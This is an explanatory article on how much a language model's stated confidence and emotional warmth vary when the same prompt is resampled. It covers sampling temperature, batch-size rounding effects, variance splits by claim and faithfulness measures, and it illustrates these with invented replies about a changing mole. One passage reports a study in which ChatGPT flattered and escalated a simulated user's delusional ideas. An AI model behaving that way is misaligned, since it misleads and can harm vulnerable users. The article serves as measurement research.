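# How much a language model's confidence and emotional tone vary when the same prompt is sampled again

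## Why the same prompt gets replies that sound different

Large language models, the programs that write replies for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually give two different replies when asked the same question twice. Sometimes the facts differ, but often only the tone does. One reply may sound confident, while the next qualifies every claim or offers sympathy.

Much of that voice comes from expressed confidence and emotional tone. Expressed confidence is how sure a reply sounds, based on flat assertions, stated percentages or hedges (words that weaken a claim, such as "probably" or "I think"). Emotional tone is a looser term, but it consists mainly of warmth, the degree to which a reply leads readers to infer good intent, friendliness and care.

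Suppose a person writes that a mole on their arm has changed shape and asks whether they should see a doctor. Here are three invented replies.

- **Certain:** "Yes. See a doctor about it within two weeks. Most moles that change shape are harmless, but a few are melanoma, a skin cancer."
- **Hedged:** "Probably, yes. I think it would be sensible to see a doctor about it within two weeks. Most moles that change shape seem to be harmless, though a few may be melanoma, a skin cancer."
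- **Comforting:** "It makes sense that this is on your mind, and you did well to notice it. Do see a doctor about it within two weeks. Most moles that change shape are harmless. A few are melanoma, a skin cancer, and you don't have to work out which on your own."

All three replies give the same advice, with the same deadline and the same reason. The hedged reply sounds less confident than the certain one. The comforting reply is about as definite as the certain one but much warmer. Expressive spread is this variation in confidence and tone among replies that make the same claim. If one reply had told the person to leave the mole alone, that would have been factual spread.

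People can deliberately change a reply's tone while trying to keep its claims the same. For an experiment on how readers judge a model's explanations, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) produced hedged, neutral and confident versions by changing marker words, using "might" and "perhaps" for the hedged tone and "definitely" and "without doubt" for the confident one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a language model do the rewriting, with a list of target hedges and an instruction to preserve the original meaning. These examples don't explain why the tone also changes when nobody asks for it.

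### One word at a time

A model writes a reply in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A complete reply produced this way is called a sample.

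Temperature is the setting that controls how often the draw lands on a less probable token. It enters the formula as a divisor. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes nearly everything. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and gives the stragglers a chance.

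*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, works through a toy example with four candidate tokens, each an action for a customer-service program. The table uses the same scores and probabilities but replaces the actions with four possible first words of a reply about the mole. "It" represents the comforting opener.

| First word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
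|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Probably | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| It | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| No | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, two samples from this distribution start with different words about 53% of the time. The chance that either of them starts with "No" is below 4%. The scores are made up, so the percentages don't describe any real model, but they show how a single distribution can spread its probability across several voices while giving nearly all of it to the same answer. Many services also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Keeping only the top three here would rule out "No" and leave all three voices possible.

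The first word affects the rest of the reply because the model computes every later probability based on the text so far, including that word. A phrase like "I think it would be sensible" follows naturally from "Probably", while an instruction follows naturally from "Yes". Two replies can therefore start to sound different at the first token, long before either mentions doctors or melanoma.

A single token can send the rest of a reply in a quite different direction. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced the idea of these "forking tokens" and found them in GPT-3.5 across seven tasks. Some were even space characters. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 multiple-choice questions. They took one worked answer to each question, went back to each token or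 sentence in it, and had the model finish the text 200 times for each likely next token. The mix of final answers hardly changed over long stretches of text, then shifted sharply, sometimes after a single token.

Both papers tracked the model's final answers, not how its replies sounded, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much it affects tone.

If replies to the same prompt diverge in tone, there is reason to suspect that they do so early. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured a model's "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged over a stretch of text. It usually falls as a reply gets longer. They also tested a raw Llama-3-70B, without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A smaller assistant model supplied one word wherever the large model's best candidate had a low probability.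 Most of those insertions came near the start, and the branching factor dropped. They hypothesize that stylistic openers such as "Sure" lead into stretches of text where few alternatives are likely.

Three replies to the same prompt can sound different even when the model has few likely words to choose from at each step. In the same measurements, assistant training cut the branching factor of the Llama models by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of a reply, from 12 to 1.2 in one case. But 1.2 is an average. It would result if roughly one token in four were an even choice between two words and all the others were fixed, and a single such choice is enough to decide between "Yes" and "Probably".

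*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models' hedges did not reliably match their internal confidence, although readers take "probably" as a sign of how confident the speaker is. Random sampling could be one cause, because the same model, with the same scores, can write "Yes" in one sample and "Probably" in another. The hedged voice may also be the rarest of the three, since *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues in which models favoured decisive wording and rarely hedged.

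### Temperature zero

The formula divides by the temperature, so when the temperature is set to zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. The replies would then be identical if the scores were the same on each run.

Rounding can make a model reply differently to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer working at ordinary precision gets 0 if it adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. *LLM-42* (2026) explains how this affects a model's replies. A company serving many users processes their requests in batches, and the same request may be in a small batch on one run and a large one on the next. The chip's routines change the order of addition to suit the batch size, which slightly shifts the model's scores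 for possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that point can differ.

Horace He identified varying batch size as the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. He sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, and got 80 different replies. When he used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In the first run, the replies were identical for their first 102 tokens, which is longer than any of the mole replies above. In this case, at least, the rounding errors changed the wording only well after the opening had set the tone.

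Rounding differences can affect accuracy more in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared. In one example from the paper, the most likely next word changed between runs. "Know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% on another.

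Rounding errors also add variation on top of ordinary sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Phrasing choices may often fall in that middle range, because several phrasings would work. However, none of these studies scored confidence or warmth, and a switch from "know" to "have" may not change how the reply sounds.

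### When a high temperature adds little

A model can give the same answer every time even at a temperature of 1, so sampling at that setting may not bring out every tone it can produce. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of a person described in a short sentence about a task such as baking a cake. Thirty of the sentences contained the word "even" and thirty contained "only". The model rated each sentence 20 times under each of four layouts of the scale, at a temperature of 1. People's ratings for the "only" sentences averaged 4.31, while the model rated all of those sentences 5 every time.

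Brousse and Radpour then ran a subset of the sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, again with 20 samples for each setting. The ratings remained highly stable. Their explanation, which follows from the formula, is that a higher temperature has little effect when the model's scores leave little probability for other replies. Suppose the model scores one rating ten points above each of the other four. That rating has 99.98% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and 97.4% at 2.

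This is good evidence about one-token verdicts from one model, but it doesn't show that a model's tone is equally fixed. A paragraph about a mole can vary at dozens of points, rather than just one as in a rating from 1 to 5. The model might almost always advise seeing a doctor but vary the wording around that advice. Little variation at a high temperature may mean that the model scores some tokens far above the rest, and raising the temperature further is a poor way to find out how replies would sound in ordinary use.

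Users often can no longer choose the temperature. According to an error message quoted in the developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, GPT-5 mini (August 2025) accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the setting has no effect on that model.

### Four ways of asking again

The person with the mole can ask again in several ways, and only some of them repeat the experiment.

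A resample is another reply to the same prompt and context, which researchers get by sending the same text in a new session. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends separate sessions so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones, and warns against consumer chat pages, which may add remembered details about the user. Lin also recommends repeating runs at temperature zero, partly because of rounding but mostly because companies update models without notice.

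A reroll is a user's request for a new reply to the same prompt, usually through a "regenerate" button. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' guidelines for designers, specifies that the button replays the exact same input and removes any messages that came after the old reply. In products that work this way, a reroll samples the model again on the same input. The user, however, has read the first reply and had some reason to ask for another. If they stop at the reply they like best, they are choosing one voice from the range the model produced.

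Rewording a question, unlike resampling it, changes the input and therefore the scores. If the user asks "Should I be scared about this mole?", a gentler reply may be a response to the word "scared". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities to users who wrote in anxious terms. Lin therefore separates consistency across rewordings from consistency across identical runs.

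When a person asks the same question again later in a conversation, the model receives a different input, because the context now includes the first question, the first reply and the fact that the person asked again. Typing "try again" also changes the input, since, as Cloudscape points out, the system treats it as a new request. If the second reply to the mole question is softer than the first, the model may be responding to signs of worry rather than varying by chance. Only resamples, and rerolls that replay the same input, can isolate the variation that comes from the model and the system that serves it.

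For the person with the mole, this variation in confidence and tone raises three questions. Is it separate from variation in facts, or does the advice tend to change when the voice does? Does it matter for safety, for instance because someone who gets the comforting reply puts off an appointment they would have made after reading the certain one? And should developers train models to reduce it, when some of the hedges may reflect real uncertainty?

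## Separating how an answer is said from what it says

To test whether how confident the replies sound varies separately from what they say, a researcher can sort the samples for one prompt into groups that make the same claim or recommendation. The researcher then scores each reply's decisiveness from 0 to 1, as the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only by the reply's wording. The variance of those scores can be split into a part between groups and a part within them. The within-group part is the expressive spread in confidence.

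Suppose a model answers the mole question ten times, and this time the advice differs. Six answers describe the mole as probably harmless and suggest no appointment, while four recommend seeing a doctor this week.

| Claim | Replies | Decisiveness | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably harmless | 6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| See a doctor this week | 4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 |

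The split rests on an identity that statisticians call the law of total variance:

total variance = Σ_g w_g (m_g − m)² + Σ_g w_g v_g

Here w_g is the share of replies in group g, m_g and v_g are the mean and variance of decisiveness in that group, and m is the mean over all ten replies, 0.64. The between-group part is 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.64)² + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.64)² = 0.0024. The within-group part is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.040. The total variance is 0.0424, and 94% of it is within the groups.

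Two of these replies picked at random disagree about seeing a doctor more often than not (24 of the 45 possible pairs), so the 94% does not mean the advice is stable. The between-group part measures only whether replies that give one answer sound surer than replies that give the other. It would be zero if both groups sounded equally sure, however much their advice differed. Factual spread therefore needs a separate measure, such as the share of pairs that disagree.

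Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same law to split the variance of a model's test scores into a part due to differences among the questions and a part due to the model answering the same question differently each time. When Wang compared pairs of models, the second part was typically larger. Combining this split with the split by claim divides the variance in decisiveness across many prompts into variance between prompts, between claims made in reply to one prompt, and between replies that make the same claim. A study that pools replies to different prompts and reports a single variance combines all three.

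Scoring errors also end up in the within-group part. If a judge model (a language model that scores other models' replies) gives 0.7 and 0.8 to two equally firm replies, the difference adds to the measured expressive spread. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts on several qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variance in a score came from text-to-text differences shared across the models, though the figure for sentiment was 74%. Using one judge throughout removes constant differences between judges, but not errors that vary from reply to reply.

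Small groups have the opposite effect, making the within-group variance come out too low, because each group's mean is calculated from the same replies it is compared with. Dividing the summed squares by eight (ten replies minus two groups) instead of ten raises the estimate from 0.040 to 0.050.

### Intrinsic confidence and faithful uncertainty

The split shows how far the voice moves, but not where it ought to be. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a standard that comes from the model's own samples. They define the model's intrinsic confidence in a claim A as

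conf(A) = 1 − (1/k) Σ_i 1[A contradicts A_i]

where A_1 to A_k are the claims in k further samples, and the bracket counts 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. They used 20 further samples. If the two pieces of advice about the mole contradict each other, the ten replies put intrinsic confidence at 0.6 for "probably harmless" and 0.4 for "see a doctor this week".

Decisiveness has a matching definition,

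dec(A) = Pr[A is true | R, Q]

which is the probability a reader would give to A after seeing only the question Q and the reply R. The faithfulness of a reply is then 1 minus the average gap |dec(A) − conf(A)| over the claims it makes. A reply expresses faithful uncertainty when the gap is zero, so that it sounds exactly as sure as the model is consistent.

Faithfulness differs from calibration, which is a match between confidence and truth. A model that gives the same wrong birth year every time, without hedging, is perfectly faithful but badly calibrated. It is also not obvious that consistency is a good stand-in for confidence. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this hypothesis on eight datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries, and found that it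 often held.

Counting contradictions avoids relying on a model's own report of its confidence, which depends on how one asks. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of asking: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels, and a decision to answer or pass with a penalty for errors. It concluded that stated confidence is not a stable property of the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites work in which a chat model was less sure of its own answer when researchers presented that answer as the user's.

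Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, to score a model over many questions. They sort replies into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. Without the equal weighting, a model that is consistent on nearly every question could score well by always sounding certain. A perfect score is 1, and a model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its faithfulness on each claim equals its intrinsic confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bins.

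With a plain prompt, the Gemini and GPT models of 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best result in that paper was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra when it was told to hedge if uncertain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models.

A model could score above that whole range without tracking its confidence at all. The 2026 paper describes 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence, which is right for a model that states every claim flatly but not in general. A model that voiced every claim at a decisiveness of 0.5 would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. Such a model would also have no expressive spread, so a cMFG score can't stand in for a measurement of spread.

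### What faithfulness implies about spread

Neither paper by Yona and colleagues explains what faithfulness would mean for repeated samples, so the step below is an inference from their definitions.

Intrinsic confidence depends on the model, the prompt and the claim. It does not depend on which reply happens to make the claim, so it is the same number for every sample in a group. A perfectly faithful model would match that number each time and would therefore voice the claim with constant decisiveness. Call the intrinsic confidence C, and suppose n replies make the claim with decisiveness D_1 to D_n and mean D̄. Then

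(1/n) Σ_j (D_j − C)² = (D̄ − C)² + (1/n) Σ_j (D_j − D̄)²

In words, the mean squared gap is the squared bias plus the expressive spread.

| Claim | C | Mean decisiveness | Squared bias | Expressive spread | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably harmless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| See a doctor this week | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| All ten replies | | | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.076 |

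The confidence in the "harmless" replies is exactly right on average, but a person who sees only one reply doesn't benefit from that, and four of the six are off by 0.3. The "doctor" replies are fairly steady but far too sure, given that the model offers this advice only four times in ten. Removing the spread would make the "harmless" replies perfectly faithful but would barely reduce the overconfidence of the "doctor" replies.

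The identity needs squared gaps, but Yona and colleagues use absolute ones. With absolute gaps, spread increases the average gap only when the scores fall on both sides of C. All four "doctor" replies score above 0.4, and their average gap is 0.3. It would still be 0.3 if all four scored 0.7. So cMFG can miss expressive spread entirely in a model that always sounds too sure.

Few published samples show one claim stated in different ways, but *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) includes some. They come from OLMo2 13B, a small open model fine-tuned to match its hedges to its intrinsic confidence. Asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the model named Woody Allen in four of five samples. It called this "certain" once, "very likely" twice and "quite likely" once. On the paper's scale, those phrases cover 0.9 to 1, 0.8 to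 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.8. Taking the middle of each range gives a variance of 0.005, an eighth of the figure in the mole example. Four replies to one question can't establish a rate, but they show that some variation in stated confidence can remain after training aimed at faithfulness.

When a model swaps one hedge for another, such as "perhaps" for "probably", the change tends to be weak evidence of a change in its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model uses each hedge for a consistent and distinct level of confidence, even if readers interpret the hedges differently. For each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences containing each hedge. These averages were close together, with a standard deviation within a dataset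 of between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. The study compared hedges across different questions, not across repeated samples of one question.

### When the reasoning differs between samples

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. In one sample, the model might recall a rule for judging moles that change. In another, it might reason loosely from general odds and reach the same advice about the mole. The reply based on the rule should arguably sound surer.

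In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measure a model's confidence in each step of a reasoning chain. They keep the prompt and all the earlier steps, sample ten continuations, and count how many are consistent with the original step. This confidence can differ between two samples that end in the same claim, so the derivation does not hold for this measure. In an extreme case, half of a model's chains end in one answer and half in the other, and each chain makes its own answer nearly certain by the last line. Intrinsic confidence is then 0.5 given only the prompt and close to 1 given the chain.

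Which number should the wording match? I think the answer depends on what the reader takes the wording to mean.

Yona and colleagues (2026) say that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A person who presses "regenerate" gets a new reasoning chain, so the relevant measure for them is confidence given the prompt alone, and the derivation holds. Someone who reads the chain to see how well it supports its conclusion needs the confidence given both the prompt and that chain. For that reader, some of the variation in confidence between samples would be justified.

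The chain of reasoning affects a model's confidence, but how much is hard to say. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' confidence estimates become more accurate as the chain proceeds. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 chains per question from nine models and compared pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. The more confident answer was the right one in 62.3% of pairs with the best measure of confidence, and in 56.1% when the model stated a number from 0 to 100, compared with 50% by chance. But the two answers in each pair differ, so the result doesn't cover replies that give the same answer and differ only in confidence.

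The measurements by Gani and colleagues don't settle the question either. In their reasoning models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a chain's decisiveness correlated at only 0.10 with confidence estimated by resampling, but at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities. They also scored the wording of the chains, not of the final replies. A more direct test would hold one chain fixed and resample only the reply. Any remaining variation in expression could not come from differences in reasoning.

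### When the groups depend on the rule

Sorting replies by claim takes judgment, and different rules give different results. Yona and colleagues discuss a model that splits its answers about Barack Obama's birthplace between "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii". Suppose the split is even. If a rule groups answers only when each implies the other, these two fall into separate groups, and confidence in "Honolulu, Hawaii" is 0.5. A rule that looks for contradictions finds none, so confidence is 1. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to decide whether each sample supports the claim, and counts a verdict of "n/a" as half. If the judge answered "n/a" for plain "Hawaii", confidence would be 0.75.

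Splitting the variance also requires every reply to belong to exactly one group. Grouping replies by contradiction alone can't guarantee this. "Hawaii" is compatible with both "Honolulu" and "Hilo", which contradict each other, so it could go with either. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) acknowledges that a reply might fit several groups but, like earlier work, assumes it fits only one. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) points out that the language model that compares meanings is itself random, so the grouping can also vary from run to run.

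These choices can create or hide expressive spread. If "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" are in one group, a faithful model may rightly sound surer of "Hawaii", because fewer samples contradict it, and the split would count that difference as spread in tone. Groups that are too narrow hide spread in tone by treating a change of wording as a change of claim. The derivation holds only when the replies in a group make claims with the same intrinsic confidence, so it helps to run the split with both a strict grouping rule and a loose one. If the within-group share changes a lot between them, the result depends heavily on the grouping.

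### When a hedge changes the advice

Some hedges reverse a claim. For example, the model that Eikema and colleagues tuned wrote, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Sorting answers by the name they contain would group this one with replies that credit Michell, but a reader will take it as a denial. The tuned model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers to 932 test questions.

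The mole example has the same flaw. A decisiveness of 0.3 means a reader would give "probably harmless" a 30% chance, and that reader may well book an appointment. If the two replies with that score were put in their own group with their scores unchanged, the within-group variance would drop from 0.040 to 0.013, or from 94% of the total to 31%, so most of the apparent variation in tone was arguably variation in advice.

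The word "probably" can be part of how an answer is said or part of what it says. In "The mole is probably harmless," it is a hedge if the claim being scored is that the mole is harmless, and the scoring instructions that Gani and colleagues gave their judge model include a "probably" sentence with a rating of 0.689. But if the claim is that the mole is *probably* harmless, the mole sentence states the odds without hedging and should score close to 1. The scorer therefore has to decide what the claim is before rating the answer.

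Hedges can also carry information. Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a single confidence number is not enough, because a model may be uncertain for different reasons, such as an ambiguous question or a gap in its knowledge. "It depends on whether the edges have become uneven" makes a reply about a mole less decisive, but it also gives the person a specific change to look for. If a hedge would change what a reader does or checks next, it is reasonable to treat it as part of the claim and count only the remaining variation as expressive.

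### Why the argument does not cover warmth

The variance split works for any score, so it can measure how much warmth varies among replies that give the same advice. The derivation does not carry over to warmth because it needs a value of C, which the samples provide for confidence but not for warmth. For example, if four in ten replies contradict a claim, a reply that sounds certain of the claim misrepresents how the model answers.

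The samples provide no target for how warm a reply about a mole should be, even if we count their contradictions. Using the model's average warmth as the target would be circular, because the bias would be zero by definition, however cold or gushing the replies were. A target could come from outside, for example from what worried patients find helpful, but a reply that missed it would be unsuitable, not unfaithful. A comforting reply and a brisk one can give the same advice with the same decisiveness, and both can be faithful.

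## Drawing the samples

To measure how much a model's confidence and emotional tone vary, a researcher needs replies that differ only because of random sampling. Everything else that shapes a reply has to stay fixed, including the prompt, the model version, the temperature and how the request reaches the model. The number of replies needed depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

### Which prompts

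A useful set includes factual, medical, emotional and moral prompts. Factual questions have checkable answers, so the researcher can also compare the model's confidence with whether its answer is correct. Replies to medical questions, such as the mole question, include advice that a reader may act on. Warmth can vary more in replies to an emotional message, such as one from someone whose closest friend has stopped speaking to them. The model may reach different verdicts on a moral question from one sample to the next, in which case the researcher can compare tone only among replies with the same verdict.

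Prompts of the same broad kind can differ widely in stability. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, and had a judge model label every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, 89% of the copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label.

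This makes extra prompts more valuable than extra replies once each prompt has a reasonable number of replies. Suppose the standard deviation of decisiveness across replies to the same prompt averages 0.10 for medical prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts. With 10 prompts and 50 replies to each, the estimated average has a standard error of about 0.016. Increasing the total to 1,000 replies by doubling the replies per prompt hardly changes that error, while doubling the prompts instead lowers it to 0.011. Lin warns against the related mistake of treating dependent replies as independent observations.

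### Which model, and when

The same model name can refer to different models at different times. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It compares results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" from October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's August results for the same name. In August, the replies contained about ten times as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour as pushback and other helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. A dated name, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", is safer than one ending in "latest".

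Pooling replies from before and after such a change inflates the spread. If two versions each supply half the replies and their mean decisiveness differs by d, the variance rises by d²/4. For example, if each version has a standard deviation of 0.10 and their means differ by 0.20, the pooled standard deviation is 0.14. Collecting all the replies to a prompt within a few hours helps, as does alternating between models when comparing them. Lin's checklist includes archiving the raw replies along with the provider, version, query date and sampling settings.

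### Memory and temperature

Each reply should come from a new conversation, with memory and personalisation switched off, because earlier turns can affect a model's answers. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models to judge patients whose own behaviour had contributed to an illness. In the main experiment, each model worked through a series of scenarios in one conversation. When each question came in a separate prompt instead, mean scores changed by an average of 0.44 points on a five-point scale.

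The natural choice of temperature is the one ordinary users get, usually the default. Some models ignore the setting, so researchers who choose another value should check that it took effect.

Where the temperature setting works, it can change the results substantially. Larsen sampled five replies to each request at each temperature and counted a "flip" when they did not all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at 1. The increase was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B (5.1% to 23.6%) than for Qwen 3 8B (12.0% to 18.4%). Some of the flips at 0 occurred because the judge model sometimes gave identical replies different labels.

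A flip rate also depends on how many replies the researcher draws. If one reply in ten gets a different label, five replies will include a flip 41% of the time and twenty will include one 88% of the time. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of replies are therefore not comparable.

### The product or the programming interface

Most researchers send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. Most other people use a chat product, which may add a hidden system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), route requests to different models, call tools such as web search, or filter the reply.

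In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026. They asked each question five times through the API and five times in the chatbot product. Two runs agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the product, so disagreements were about two-thirds more common in the product. The gap in agreement was largest for GPT 5.4 Thinking (96.5% through the API and 90.9% in the product) and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 (98.4% and 97.8%).

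The system prompt may account for much of this. For the five systems whose system prompts had circulated publicly, adding them to the API requests lowered agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the product's agreement. But adding the prompts did not close the gap in accuracy, and neither did changing the temperature or the reasoning budget. Wang and colleagues also could not confirm that the API and the product used exactly the same model.

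They measured correctness, and results on measures closer to tone are mixed. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues graded, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the product, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the product. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. They graded only 14 conversations for each model and route. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models by both routes and found lower hostility scores through the API.

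No simple correction turns API results into product results, so a study of what users see should sample the product, even though this is slower and a company's terms may restrict automated use. Wang and colleagues' controls are a good starting point. They opened a fresh browser profile for each run and a new chat for each question, and turned off memory and (where possible) tools. They also kept to one network and one subscription tier, and submitted the matching API requests within seconds. A study of how sampling itself changes the tone is easier to run through the API, where fewer hidden parts can vary.

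### New chats or rerolls

In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) submitted a 26-question physics test to ChatGPT-4 sixty times, opening a new chat for each question each time, 1,560 in all. Pressing "regenerate" could have saved time, but they avoided it because a regenerated answer tended to be deliberately different from the one before. They mention this tendency in passing and give no figures for it.

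If a product behaves this way, its rerolls are not independent draws, and they will make the spread look larger than it is. This could happen if the product sends the first reply, or a request for something different, along with the original question. Rerolls from a button that follows Cloudscape's specification would work as well as new chats. Products differ and change, so we can't tell from a 2023 observation how any current button works.

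A researcher can test whether the reroll button makes replies depend on earlier ones by checking whether a reply and its reroll differ in voice more often than replies from two new chats. If replies from two new chats differ half the time, detecting a rise to 70% among rerolls takes about 90 pairs of each kind, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. For a study of people who reroll, rerolled replies are still the right ones to collect even if they depend on earlier replies, because they are what those people see.

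### How many replies

When scores are roughly normal, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from N replies is about

1 / √(2(N − 1))

This follows from the standard result that the relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/(N − 1)), because taking a square root halves the relative error. The last column of the table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation when the measured value is 0.10.

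| Replies | Relative error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.052 to 0.629 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.069 to 0.183 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.084 to 0.125 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.088 to 0.116 |

Ten replies can show that a model's tone varies, but they give only a rough estimate of how much. With 50 replies from each of two models, one model's spread has to be nearly 30% larger than the other's before the difference can be distinguished from sampling error.

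For expressive spread, N includes only replies that make the same claim. If four in ten replies to the mole question recommend seeing a doctor this week, it takes about 125 draws to get 50 that do.

Rare replies need a different calculation. If a kind of reply occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 2%, it takes 149 draws to bring that chance to 95%. With 100 draws, the number used in a RAND study described later, the chance is 87%.

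Seeing one such reply doesn't establish how common such replies are. A sample of 149 would contain about three on average, so the estimated rate would have a relative error of 57%. Reducing that error to 20% takes about 1,225 draws.

Rare replies also make the formula for the standard deviation less reliable, because it assumes roughly normal scores. Suppose 98% of replies sound exactly alike and 2% sound alarmed. A sample of 50 draws then has a 36% chance of including no alarmed reply, which would make the measured spread zero.

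### Why studies settle on different numbers

Larsen's paper recommends at least three replies per prompt, which is enough for its purpose of finding the most common label. For Llama 3.1 8B, with all four temperatures pooled, a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the majority of three and 97.8% for the majority of ten. The recommended number rises with temperature, from one reply at 0 to three at low settings and more at high ones, and is ten when temperatures are pooled. At a temperature of 1, one reply matched the majority of five 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 94.8% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of small samples, because the replies being tested are also part of the majority they are compared with.

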